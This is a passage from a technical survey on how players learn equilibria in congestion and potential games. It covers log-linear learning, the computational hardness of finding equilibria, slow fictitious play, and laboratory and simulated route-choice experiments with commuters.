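With many players, the state with the lowest potential can be the most common state and still almost never occur. Suppose 100 drivers each choose between a road that always costs 1 and a road that always costs 2, and β is 1. Each driver is on the slower road 27 per cent of the time, so all 100 are on the faster one only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the time. Each other state is less likely, but there are about 10³⁰ of them. β must be about 9 for all 100 drivers to be on the faster road 99 per cent of the time.

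Shah and Shin examine this effect in games where all players have the same strategies. They scale the potential to lie between 0 and 1 for any number of players, so one player's switch changes it by only about 1/*n*. Unless β grows at least in proportion to *n*, the number of ways to spread out evenly outweighs the players' preferences. With β that large, they give an example in which reaching the best state takes time exponential in *n*.

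In that example, two options each become more attractive as more players choose them. Everyone starts on the inferior option, and switching benefits a player only after a third of the players have switched. This barrier does not arise when roads slow down as they fill up and every driver picks one road from the same list. Whenever the loads do not minimise Φ, some driver can lower Φ by switching roads.

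Shah and Shin address this by having each player revise at a rate inversely proportional to the share of players on their route, so players on rarely used routes revise more often. They reason that someone who finds few others making the same choice will be anxious to check it. Every route then has the same number of revisions, which exactly cancels the advantage of even splits. The value of β needed for a given accuracy no longer depends on *n*, and the time bound grows only as *n* ln ln *n*.

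The constant in that bound is enormous, however. For two routes, an accuracy of 0.1 and a potential that changes by at most the total change in the routes' shares, the paper's formula requires a β of about 203. The time bound contains the factor e^(3β), which is then about 10²⁶⁴. The result shows how time scales with the number of players, but the bound is too large to give a useful estimate of how long they would take.

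The same approach works when players join and leave. If at most one player joins or leaves in any period of length Λ, and Λ is at least of order e^(4β)/ε², the expected potential stays within ε of the best possible. Getting closer to equilibrium therefore requires the population to change more slowly.

Slow mixing is sometimes harmless. *Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution in Congestion Games* (Kleer, 2021) gives an example with two players and two roads, where a road has no delay with one user and a delay of φ for each of two users. The potential is lowest when the players take different roads, which they can do in two ways. To switch from one way to the other, they must first share a road, which takes about e^(βφ) steps. Until then they are already at a global minimum, so the slow mixing affects only who uses which road.

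Kleer adds random swaps, in which two players exchange routes. In a class of networks called extension-parallel, which includes parallel roads, the mixing time is then at most about

*n*³ · [ln *n* + ln ln P + ln(2βΦₘₐₓ/ε²)],

where P is the number of routes, Φₘₐₓ is the highest potential and ε is the permitted distance from the Gibbs distribution. For 100 players, ten routes, βΦₘₐₓ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 18 million steps, whereas a bound exponential in βΦₘₐₓ would have more than 400 digits. A selfish player would often refuse a swap, since one of the two usually loses by it. But swaps do not change the load on any road, so the loads settle just as well without them.

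### Moving at once, limited choices and noisy costs

Detailed balance relies on one player revising at a time. In the game of two balls and two bins with β = 5, players who take turns share a link 0.7 per cent of the time. If both revise in every round, they share a link half the time, whatever β is. Once they share a link, they usually both switch in each round, as they would under best responses, and they stay together for about 75 rounds on average until only one of them switches. Simultaneous revision does less harm in the detour game, where the players are still at the better equilibrium 99.3 per cent of the time.

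According to *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012), when all players revise at once, the mixing time grows exponentially with β in some games and stays bounded in others. The same is true when players take turns.

Players don't have to take strict turns, though. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) relaxes the rule's assumptions and shows that play still concentrates on the best potential when players revise independently, if each does so rarely enough. When each of the two players in the two-link game revises in one round out of ten, they again share a link only 0.7 per cent of the time.

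Another assumption is that players can choose any of their routes each time they revise. Suppose two players always have the same cost, shown below, and the column player can move only one column at a time.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The best state is D with L, but play concentrates on U with R if the column player applies the log-linear rule to the columns within reach. To leave U with R, the column player must make two mistakes, first moving to M at an extra cost of 9 and then choosing L when R, also within reach, costs 9 less. Leaving the best state takes a single mistake costing 10. Play concentrates on the best state if players instead pick one reachable alternative at random and compare only that with their current choice. The column player at M then sometimes compares M only with L, which costs the same, so leaving U with R takes a single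 mistake of 9.

Noise in the costs that players see acts much like a lower β. Suppose that at every revision in the detour game, the cost difference a player sees is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, with equal probability. With β = 5, this noise raises the probability that a player at the better equilibrium switches from 0.0009 to 0.0055, and lowers the share of time spent at that equilibrium from 99.6 to 98.2 per cent.

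*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that if players' costs differ slightly, so that the game has a potential only to within δ, the stochastically stable states still come close to optimising that potential. They may fall short by up to roughly 4δ times the number of states, so in a large game the guarantee is useful only if δ is tiny.

### The lowest potential and the lowest total cost

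Even players who reach the global minimum of Φ may not minimise their total cost. Suppose two players choose between road A, whose cost to each user equals its load, and road B, whose cost is always 2.5. If both take A, Φ is 3 and their total cost is 4. If they split, Φ and the total cost are both 3.5. Log-linear learning with a large β therefore keeps both on A most of the time. Their average total cost rises from 3.80 at β = 1 to 3.93 at β = 5, and it approaches 4 as β grows further.

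The loss is bounded when each road's cost is a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of its load. Total cost then lies between Φ and 2Φ in every state, so the state with the lowest potential has a total cost at most twice the lowest possible.

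## Games in which equilibrium is hard to reach

If a learning rule reached equilibrium quickly in every congestion game, and each player's calculations were quick, a computer could find an equilibrium quickly by simulating the players. So if no fast algorithm for finding equilibria exists, no such learning rule exists either. Finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, which is evidence that no fast algorithm for it exists. Players who may randomise have an easier task because they can also settle on a mixed equilibrium, and computer scientists needed a different class of problems to measure how hard it is to find one.

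### Finding where gradient descent stops

The model problem for this class is to find a point where gradient descent on a smooth function nearly stops, meaning that the next step would move by at most ε. The function is defined on a bounded region with flat sides, such as a square. At an exact stopping point, either the slope is zero or the sides of the region block every downhill direction. The point may be a minimum, a saddle or a maximum.

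The exact stopping points of the expected potential Φ of an atomic game are the game's Nash equilibria, because Φ has a downhill direction only if some player could lower their expected cost by shifting probability. In the game of two balls and two bins, the stopping points are the two splits and the saddle.

Gradient descent always has a stopping point, which can be proved in two ways. First, each step lowers the function, so the steps cannot keep making progress forever. This local search argument places the problem of finding a stopping point in PLS. Second, a step of gradient descent is a continuous map from the region to itself, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map leaves some point fixed. This places the problem in PPAD, a class that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

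The standard PPAD problem is to find the end of a line. A network has up to 2ⁿ points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and one known point has an arrow out but none in. The network is too large to list, so it is described only by a short program that computes the neighbours of any given point. Following the arrows from the known point must lead to an end, but that can take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, which need not have a potential, is PPAD-complete.

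In 2011 Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS (continuous local search) for problems that combine both arguments, such as the gradient descent problem. They conjectured that CLS was smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that the two are equal, by showing that the gradient descent problem is as hard as any problem in the overlap, even for a function on a square.

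The proof combines an end-of-line problem and a local search problem into one function on a square. Paths across the square represent the arrows of the end-of-line problem. The function falls along arrows that lead to a higher-numbered point and rises along the others. Gradient descent can stop at the end of a line, which solves the end-of-line problem, but it can also stop where a falling path meets a rising one. Each such meeting point contains a labyrinth in which descent can stop only at solutions to the local search problem. Any stopping point therefore solves one of the two problems.

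Given any problem from PPAD and any problem from PLS, a fast method for finding stopping points would therefore solve at least one of the two. Decades of work on the two classes have produced no such method. Hubáček and Yogev have also shown that CLS is hard if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

### From functions to congestion games

Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is as hard as finding a stopping point of gradient descent to exponential precision. It is no harder because the equilibria are the stopping points of gradient descent on the game's expected potential. Proving that it is no easier requires a way to turn any smooth function on a square into a game.

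The construction begins with two teams that each choose a point in the square, *x* and *y*. Every player tries to minimise the squared distance between the points plus a small multiple of *f*. The distance matters most, so each team's best reply is close to the other team's average position, and in equilibrium both stay near one point even if they randomise. If *f* slopes there, a team that moves a small distance *d* downhill adds about d² to the squared distance but reduces the *f* term by an amount proportional to *d*, so a small enough move lowers the total. An equilibrium can therefore occur only near a stopping point of *f*.

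The teams need exponentially many positions to reach the required precision, so each player controls only one binary digit of a coordinate. Moving from 0111 to 1000 would then require four players to switch at once, so Babichenko and Rubinstein add a player who can overrule all the trailing digits and make the move alone. Other players calculate *f*, one step each.

In the finished game, each resource stands for a combination of choices by five players and matters only if all five make those choices. Because the resources and strategies don't represent roads and routes, the theorem left open whether equilibrium could be easier to reach for traffic on a real network.

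### Road networks with linear costs

Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) closed this gap in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*. They proved that finding an exact mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete for drivers on a road network where each road's travel time is proportional to its load, even if the network has no directed cycles.

The proof starts from quadratic functions on a box, for which finding a stopping point was already known to be CLS-complete. Quadratic functions can contain squares, but the expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities. For example, z² − z has only one stopping point between 0 and 1, at z = ½. Using two copies of the variable, x and y, and replacing twice the function by 2xy − x − y removes the square but adds stopping points. Apart from a constant, the new function is the potential of two balls and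 two bins, so it also has stopping points where the balls are in different bins. There, one copy is 0 and the other is 1, and neither value gives the answer ½.

Extra terms cannot rule out such solutions altogether. A function without squares always reaches its lowest value at some point where every variable is 0 or 1, but the original function may have no stopping point of that form. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan therefore give two ways to decode a solution.

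In the second way, they restate the problem as a search over yes-or-no choices. They lay a fine grid over the box and look for a grid point from which no single step lowers the function. If the grid is fine enough, such a point can be rounded to an exact stopping point. A standard conversion turns this search into dividing a network's points into two groups, a problem that Ackermann and colleagues also used for pure equilibria. Each point of the network then gets a switch, set to 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and its own two-copy version of the original function.

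The potential links the switches to the copies so that every equilibrium falls into one of two cases:

- Some switch is strictly between 0 and 1. The slope with respect to that switch must then be zero. The same slope is what would push its two copies apart, so the copies agree, and their common value is a stopping point of the original function.
- Every switch is 0 or 1. The switches then describe a division that no single change can improve, which translates back into a stopping point through the grid.

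The last step turns this potential into a road network. Each player becomes a driver with two sensible routes through a grid of roads. For any two drivers, each route of one meets each route of the other on a single road, and that road's cost encodes how the two choices affect each other. Fixed costs on other roads make every other route worse, whatever the other drivers do. Since linear costs have no fixed part, the construction approximates one by adding to each such road 16N³ drivers who have no alternative route, where N is the number of original drivers. With ten original drivers, that is 16,000 extra cars per road, so one more car raises the road's cost by less than 0.01 per cent.

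### Two digits or thirty

These results are consistent with the learning rules whose time to equilibrium grows only as a power of 1/ε, because the difficulty arises when ε is very small. In a game with 100 players and 1,000 roads, each costing at most 1, Φ is at most 100,000. If players take turns and switch only to save more than ε, play stops within 100,000/ε switches.

| Tolerance ε | Switches allowed by the bound | Time at a billion switches per second |
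|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 million | 0.01 seconds |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁸ years |

Writing down 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes only 100 binary digits, or about 30 decimal places. Each extra binary digit doubles the bound, so the bound is not polynomial in the number of digits. Gradient descent does worse, since lowering ε from 0.01 to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ multiplies 1/ε² by about 10⁵⁶.

The hardness theorems apply to exact equilibria and to tolerances whose number of digits grows with the game. If ε is fixed, or shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the game's size, learning rules with bounds polynomial in that size and 1/ε still take polynomial time. Here ε is an absolute amount, whereas in Skopalik and Vöcking's hardness result for approximate pure equilibria, the tolerance is a percentage of each player's own cost, which can be far stricter for players whose costs are tiny.

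### Convexity as the dividing line

For a continuous flow of traffic, it is practical to compute an equilibrium even to a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In the two-road game, a planner can start by checking an even split. The cost is 0.5 on road one and 0.25 on road two, so road one's equilibrium share is below ½. When road one's share is ¼, the costs are 0.25 and 0.375, so its equilibrium share is above ¼. Each check halves the remaining range, and 100 checks locate the equilibrium share, ⅓, to within 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

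The centre of gravity method, which Babichenko and Rubinstein cite, does the same with many routes. It computes the slope of the potential at the centre of gravity of the region that may contain the minimum, then discards the uphill side. Because the potential is convex, no point on that side can be lower than the centre. Each cut removes at least 37 per cent of the region. With ten independent route shares and a potential that varies by at most 1, getting within 0.01 of the minimum potential takes about 100 cuts, and getting within 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 1,500.

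The method fails for the expected potential of an atomic game because that function is not convex. In the game of two balls and two bins, suppose the players use link A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. At this point, the expected potential has a nonzero slope only in the second player's probability, and it increases with that probability. The method therefore discards the region where the second player's probability exceeds ½, which contains one of the two splits that minimize Φ. In a larger game, the remaining region is not guaranteed to contain an equilibrium.

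Some atomic games are easy despite this. When all drivers make the same trip and costs never fall with load, a planner can find an equilibrium by computing a minimum-cost flow, which can always consist of whole cars. If drivers have different origins and destinations, the minimum-cost flow may send half a car along each of two routes. A driver who chooses between the routes at random does not reproduce this flow, because each road then carries either the whole car or none of it.

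### What players must learn from one another

The results about CLS depend on the unproved assumption that its problems have no fast algorithms. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, found a limit on learning speed that does not depend on this assumption. It applies when each player knows only the costs that affect them and must learn the rest by watching what others do. Each round of play reveals a limited amount of information, so a learning rule needs at least enough rounds to reveal the information required to find an equilibrium.

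With *n* players who each have two strategies, the amount of communication needed to find an equilibrium grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some multiple of √n. This bound holds even if the players cooperate fully and have unlimited computing power. It applies to congestion games in which players do not know the cost functions of resources that only others can use. Like the CLS result, it concerns exact equilibria or exponentially small tolerances. If every player knows all the cost functions, they don't need to communicate, and only the computational limit remains.

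### Rules that are slow in easy games

Some learning rules take exponentially long to reach even a rough approximation of equilibrium, including in games whose equilibrium is obvious. The oldest example is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950. In each round, every player chooses the strategy that would have done best in total against the others' past choices. Monderer and Shapley proved that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in potential games, but did not establish how fast.

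Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, showed that it can take more than exponentially long in the number of strategies. Two players receive the same payoff, one choosing the row and the other the column. Their example with six strategies is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
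| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs from 1 to 11 form a spiral from the bottom left corner to the centre. At each step exactly one player can gain by switching, and that player gains 1. Players who start at the corner and take turns playing best responses therefore reach 11 in ten switches.

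Under fictitious play, the next strategy on the spiral starts with a total of zero and catches up with the current one by 1 per round. The player can't switch until the next strategy has closed the current one's lead, which has been growing since play began. The players spend 846 rounds at payoff 6, then 5,923 at 7, 47,384 at 8, 426,457 at 9 and 4.3 million at 10. They first reach 11 after about 4.7 million rounds, or about 2.6 million if they switch as soon as two totals are equal.

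Multiplicative weights has the same inertia. Suppose one route has been better by 1 minute for 1,000 rounds and then becomes worse by 1 minute. The player's odds depend on the routes' total travel times, so they take another 1,000 rounds to become even again. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 takes ten rounds, because it caps the route's probability at 1 and then lowers it by 0.05 per round.

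Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, proved that this inertia can make learning very slow. Their result covers rules that choose the strategy with the best past total, subject to a penalty that makes players mix. These include multiplicative weights and a version of gradient descent that keeps running totals. On a variant of the spiral with *m* strategies per player, such rules can need at least 2^(*cm* ln *m*) rounds, for some constant *c* > 0, even if ε shrinks only as a power of 1/*m*. Ordinary gradient descent reaches that precision in polynomial time.

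With more players, fictitious play can be slower still. If *n* players have two strategies each, the states are the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues construct a path along the cube's edges in which each corner is adjacent to no earlier corner except the one just before it, and they raise the common payoff by 1 at each step. Such a path can visit a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ corners, and fictitious play stays at the *k*-th corner for at least (k − 1)! rounds. For seven players the longest such path has 50 steps, so fictitious play needs more than 10⁶⁰ rounds in a game with 128 states.

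Anagnostides and colleagues built their slow game for regret matching on the same spiral. *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) has since proved that the totals of regret matching⁺ stay bounded in every potential game if players take turns. This settles the open question about how the totals grow, and it gives the 1/ε² bound without forgetting, provided players ignore small savings.

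Fictitious play can also be slow outside potential games. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) found that in two-player zero-sum games, the distance of average play from equilibrium can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/k) for any whole number *k* ≥ 2.

### Ordinary traffic

The hardness theorems concern the worst game of each size. If CLS problems have no fast algorithms, no practical rule reaches exact equilibrium quickly in every atomic game. Equilibrium may still be easy to reach in a particular city's network. The hard networks need precisely chosen costs and thousands of drivers with no alternative route, and there is no evidence that real roads have this structure.

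Drivers gain little from an exact equilibrium. On a one-hour trip, a tolerance of 1 per cent is 36 seconds, which is far coarser than the precision at which the hardness theorems apply. Rush-hour traffic also resembles a continuous flow, and a planner can compute the equilibrium of such a flow efficiently.

The lower bounds for particular rules are more relevant to behaviour, because they apply at coarse tolerances and people may well judge routes by their whole past experience. But the spiral is an artificial game, in which each player has to find, in a fixed order, strategies that were worthless until the other player's last move. Drivers who give more weight to recent trips would also avoid its long waits.

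The theorems mean that a potential function alone cannot justify assuming that players are at an exact Nash equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein see this as a reason to analyse outcomes that players can reach more easily, such as correlated equilibria. Some efficiency results also hold for such outcomes. In atomic games with linear costs, the total cost at any Nash equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total cost. The same limit holds at any coarse correlated equilibrium, which players with low regret approach on average.

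## Route choice by people and simulated commuters

Experiments with people can test whether travellers behave like any of the learners in these theories. In the usual design, the same group chooses among the same few routes many times, a computer calculates travel times from the loads, and players earn more for shorter trips. Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments*, trace the method to work by Iida and others in 1992. Average loads in that experiment came close to equilibrium, but loads kept fluctuating widely from round to round. Later experiments have had the same result.

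### Two hundred commutes in Bonn

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), groups of 18 people, mostly law and economics students, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The travel time was 6 plus 2 per driver on the main road and 12 plus 3 per driver on the side road. Players did not know these formulas, only that the main road was faster when both roads had the same number of drivers. In each round they earned 40 points minus their travel time, at 0.015 German marks per point.

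At a pure Nash equilibrium, 12 players take the main road, 6 take the side road, and every travel time is 30. The six players on the side road can be chosen in 18,564 ways. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player takes the main road with probability 0.68. Players learned only their own travel time in six sessions, and also saw the time on the other road in six others.

| | Pure equilibrium | Symmetric mixed equilibrium | Players who saw their own road | Players who saw both roads |
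|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average load on the side road | 6 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation of that load | 0 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Road changes per round | 0 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The average load on the side road was within 0.17 of the equilibrium in every session, but play never settled. If the loads followed a bell curve with these standard deviations, exactly six drivers would take the side road in fewer than a quarter of rounds. An average load near equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that individual drivers have settled on a route. Similarly, under average-iterate convergence, play can keep changing even as its average converges.

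Selten and colleagues also rejected the symmetric mixed equilibrium, because it predicts too few drivers on the side road and 72 per cent more road changes than they observed. However, less frequent changes do not make the loads steadier if players change roads independently of one another. The loads then vary as much as if everyone chose a road at random each day.

The fluctuations made trips only slightly longer. The travel-time formulas imply an average trip of about 30.9 when players saw only their own road, 3 per cent longer than at equilibrium. The average player would have saved only about 0.2 per trip by always taking the main road. Players can have such low regret without settling, because players who randomised as in the mixed equilibrium would also have no regret on average.

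Still, in every session, players who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Four of the 216 players never left the main road.

Information about the other road reduced switching by about 11 per cent. The reduction was statistically significant for the median number of changes but only weakly significant for the mean. Selten and colleagues suggest that players who see only their own road must sometimes take the other one to learn about it, as the theory of bandit feedback assumes.

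*Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which giving every user congestion information reduced efficiency at first but improved it in the long run. Models in which people rely on a small sample of past experiences captured how players switched between routes.

### Why the average is right when individuals keep moving

People respond to a bad trip in different ways. In the Bonn game, a trip longer than 30 always means that the other road was faster, so a gradient step would shift probability towards it. Selten and colleagues classified 44 per cent of players as direct responders, whose odds of changing roads were more than three times as high after a bad trip as after a good one. Another 14 per cent were contrary responders, whose odds of changing were more than three times as high after a good trip as after a bad one. A contrary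 responder may expect others to crowd onto whichever road was fast last time. The remaining players showed no strong tendency either way.

Selten and colleagues reproduced this mixture with simulated players who all started out identical. Each player chose among four strategies: main road, side road, direct response and contrary response. The probability of choosing a strategy was proportional to a small starting value plus the points that strategy had earned so far. Of 12,100 combinations of starting values, only one kept all six statistics within the range observed in the twelve sessions. The players became different from one another because early luck reinforced different strategies. As points accumulate, each trip changes the probabilities less, so the model behaves like a learner with shrinking steps. By round 200, a player has about 1,800 points in total, and one more trip changes the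 probabilities by less than 1 per cent.

Qi and colleagues measured people's responses in more detail, with 312 students at Tianjin University and eight networks. Most groups had 16 drivers and played 80 to 100 rounds, and everyone saw the travel times on all routes after each round. In one network, the travel time is 10 plus 4 per driver on route 1 and 24 plus 6 per driver on route 2. At equilibrium, 11 drivers take route 1 and 5 take route 2, and the observed averages were 10.9 and 5.1. The table gives the share of drivers who switched routes after a round, depending on how their route's travel time compared with that of the other route.

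| Travel time compared with the other route | Drivers who left route 1 | Drivers who left route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 shorter | 15% | 14% |
| 20 shorter | 12% | 29% |
| 10 shorter | 18% | 31% |
| 10 longer | 21% | 40% |
| 20 longer | 27% | 48% |
| 30 longer | 35% | 57% |

Drivers were more likely to leave a slow route, but many also left a fast one. Under gradient descent with full information, nobody would switch to the slower route, and switching would stop once travel times were equal. According to the curves Qi and colleagues fitted to their data, 17 per cent of drivers on route 1 and 33 per cent of those on route 2 still switch when the times are equal. With 11 and 5 drivers on the two routes, about 1.9 leave route 1 and 1.7 leave route 2, so the flows almost cancel and the average load stays near equilibrium.

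Qi and colleagues attribute the different leaving rates to a stronger attachment to some routes, perhaps because people avoid routes whose travel times vary more. Whatever the cause, loads can stay steady only if the smaller route loses a larger share of its drivers. Otherwise, it would keep growing.

The group as a whole shifts toward the faster route. When 13 drivers are on route 1 and 3 are on route 2, route 1 takes 20 units longer. At the observed rates, about 3.5 drivers then leave route 1 and 0.9 leave route 2, a net shift of 2.6 drivers to route 2. Reaching equilibrium requires a shift of 2.

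In all five two-route networks, the fitted curves imply that the group removes, on average, between 99 and 111 per cent of a small deviation from its usual loads in a single round. If traffic were a divisible flow that adjusted this way, it would settle almost at once. The persistent fluctuations therefore look like chance rather than the oscillation that oversized steps produce. If drivers switch independently at the fitted rates, the standard deviation of the load is between 1.6 and 1.9, and the observed values ranged from 1.5 to 1.95.

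Even this correction is only partly a response to travel times. Roughly half to two thirds of it arises because a route with more drivers than usual also has more drivers who leave for no apparent reason. People's adjustments thus resemble a gradient step only in the group's average direction, with much random switching and a strong tendency to stay put. In *Route vs. Segment*, the traffic of large groups in a more complex network also converged quickly to the equilibrium pattern. The paper's learning model likewise combines regret avoidance with inertia.

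Fluctuations matter more on roads where each extra driver adds more delay than the last. Qi and colleagues tested one network of this kind. The smallest of its three routes carried 4.13 drivers on average, close to the equilibrium load of 4, but its average travel time was 78 instead of 70 because busy rounds added more delay than quiet rounds saved.

Drivers on real roads may care about more than travel time. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) points out that laboratory results may not transfer, because travel time is the only objective by design in the laboratory, while the motives of real drivers are unclear.

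### Fitting mirror descent to players

A more direct test is to fit one of the learning rules to what people do. *Continuous and Discrete Dynamics For Online Learning and Convex Optimization* (Krichene, 2016) reports an online game in which ten anonymous players each controlled a share of the traffic on a network with linear costs. In each of 25 rounds, players used sliders to divide their traffic among their routes, then saw the cost of each of those routes. This is close to the setting of Chen and Lu's theorem, except that each player controls enough traffic to affect congestion noticeably.

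The players made large changes at first, and the potential then stayed close to its minimum for most of the game. In round 22 one player made a large change, the potential rose sharply, and others changed their splits considerably in the next round.

Krichene assumed that players follow multiplicative weights with unknown step sizes. For each player and round, he looked for the step size that brings the rule's predicted next split closest to the actual one, as measured by KL divergence. This is a convex problem, so it is easy to solve. He also fitted a version in which a player's step size in round *t* is θt^(−α), which has two parameters per player, θ and α, instead of one per round.

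The thesis does not list the estimated step sizes, so it gives no typical value for a human player. Its plots show that the fitted splits closely follow the actual ones. This is a lenient test when every round has its own step, because with two routes that both carry traffic, some positive step exactly reproduces any shift towards the faster one. The test is harder with four routes, where a single step must fit three independent changes.

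As a stricter test, Krichene used the steps fitted so far to predict the players' splits one to seven rounds ahead, and the errors grew with the horizon. Fitting a separate step for each round worked best one round ahead, but the two-number formula was better overall. The average error stayed below about 0.06 on the distance scale, which is the error of predicting an even split between two routes when the true split is 67 to 33. Krichene compared versions of the model only with one another, not with the simple forecast that players repeat their last split, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the learning rule.

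In 10 of the 240 updates, about 4 per cent, players shifted traffic towards routes that had cost more. Half of the players did so at least once. In one case, a player cut the share of the lowest-cost route from 31 to 29 per cent and raised that of a higher-cost route from 20 to 25 per cent. The best-fitting step size for such updates would be negative, so Krichene required step sizes to be at least zero.

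An error rate of 4 per cent is low, since random changes would go the wrong way about half the time, although players who changed nothing also count as consistent with the model. The Tianjin drivers left a faster route far more often, possibly because a driver who picks one route must either stay or switch completely, whereas a slider lets a player move a little traffic. The slider data give some support to gradient-like learning by players who divide a flow, but the sample is only ten people.

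### Commuters who learn at different speeds

If people learn at different speeds, some may gain at the expense of others. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulated this with 200 commuters, half from each of two starting points. Each commuter keeps an estimate of how good each route is and, after a trip, moves the estimate for that route a fraction α of the way towards the latest experience. Commuters take the route with the best estimate, except when they pick one at random, which they do less and less often over 10,000 rounds.

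Both groups explore equally, and α averages 0.2 across the population. In the most unequal case, one group learns five times as fast as the other (α = 0.33 versus 0.067). If we ignore the model's allowance for future trips, a fast learner's old estimate for a route loses half its weight after about two trips on that route, and a slow learner's after about ten.

The more realistic of the two networks is a simplified Amsterdam metro, in which commuters from the west and the east travel to Central Station. Travel times are based on the schedule and rise with crowding. At equilibrium, without any learning, each new line reduces total travel time and narrows the gap between the two groups, although the West–Amstel line slightly lengthens the trip from the east.

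| Network | Average cost from the west | Average cost from the east | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 62.0 | 35.0 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 43.6 | 29.9 | 13.75 |
| With a further West–Amstel line | 35.5 | 31.0 | 4.5 |

When commuters learn, total cost reaches the equilibrium value in the first two networks at every ratio of learning speeds, though it can take thousands of rounds when the speeds are very different. In the first network, the group that learns faster gradually loses its advantage. After the North–South line opens, the western commuters' trips stay longer than at equilibrium if the eastern commuters learn faster. With the West–Amstel line, total cost stays above the equilibrium value for some ratios, and faster learners keep an advantage in several cases.

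These gaps are measured against the equilibrium of the same network. A slow-learning group can do worse than at equilibrium and still have much shorter trips than before the North–South line opened. Even with equal learning speeds, the gap between the groups kept oscillating after the opening.

The other network is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer at equilibrium. When both groups learn equally fast, their trips take about the same time. When one group learns faster, its trips are persistently shorter, although total cost is about the same. Michailidis and colleagues report that the new link raises total equilibrium cost from 300 to 400. However, the paper's travel-time formulas give 400 with or without the link, so the size of the effects in this network is hard to interpret.

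Lasting gaps are plausible in such a model. Once random exploration has nearly stopped, a commuter who underestimates a good route has little chance to correct the mistake. Drivers in *A payoff based learning procedure and its application to traffic games* also update only their estimate of the route they took, but they choose at random with probabilities that depend on all their estimates, so they keep trying every route and can correct old mistakes.

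Michailidis and colleagues assume the difference in speeds rather than measure it. They motivate it with evidence that people in low-income neighbourhoods explore less and that people with more resources tolerate more risk. But that evidence is about exploration, which the simulation keeps the same for both groups.
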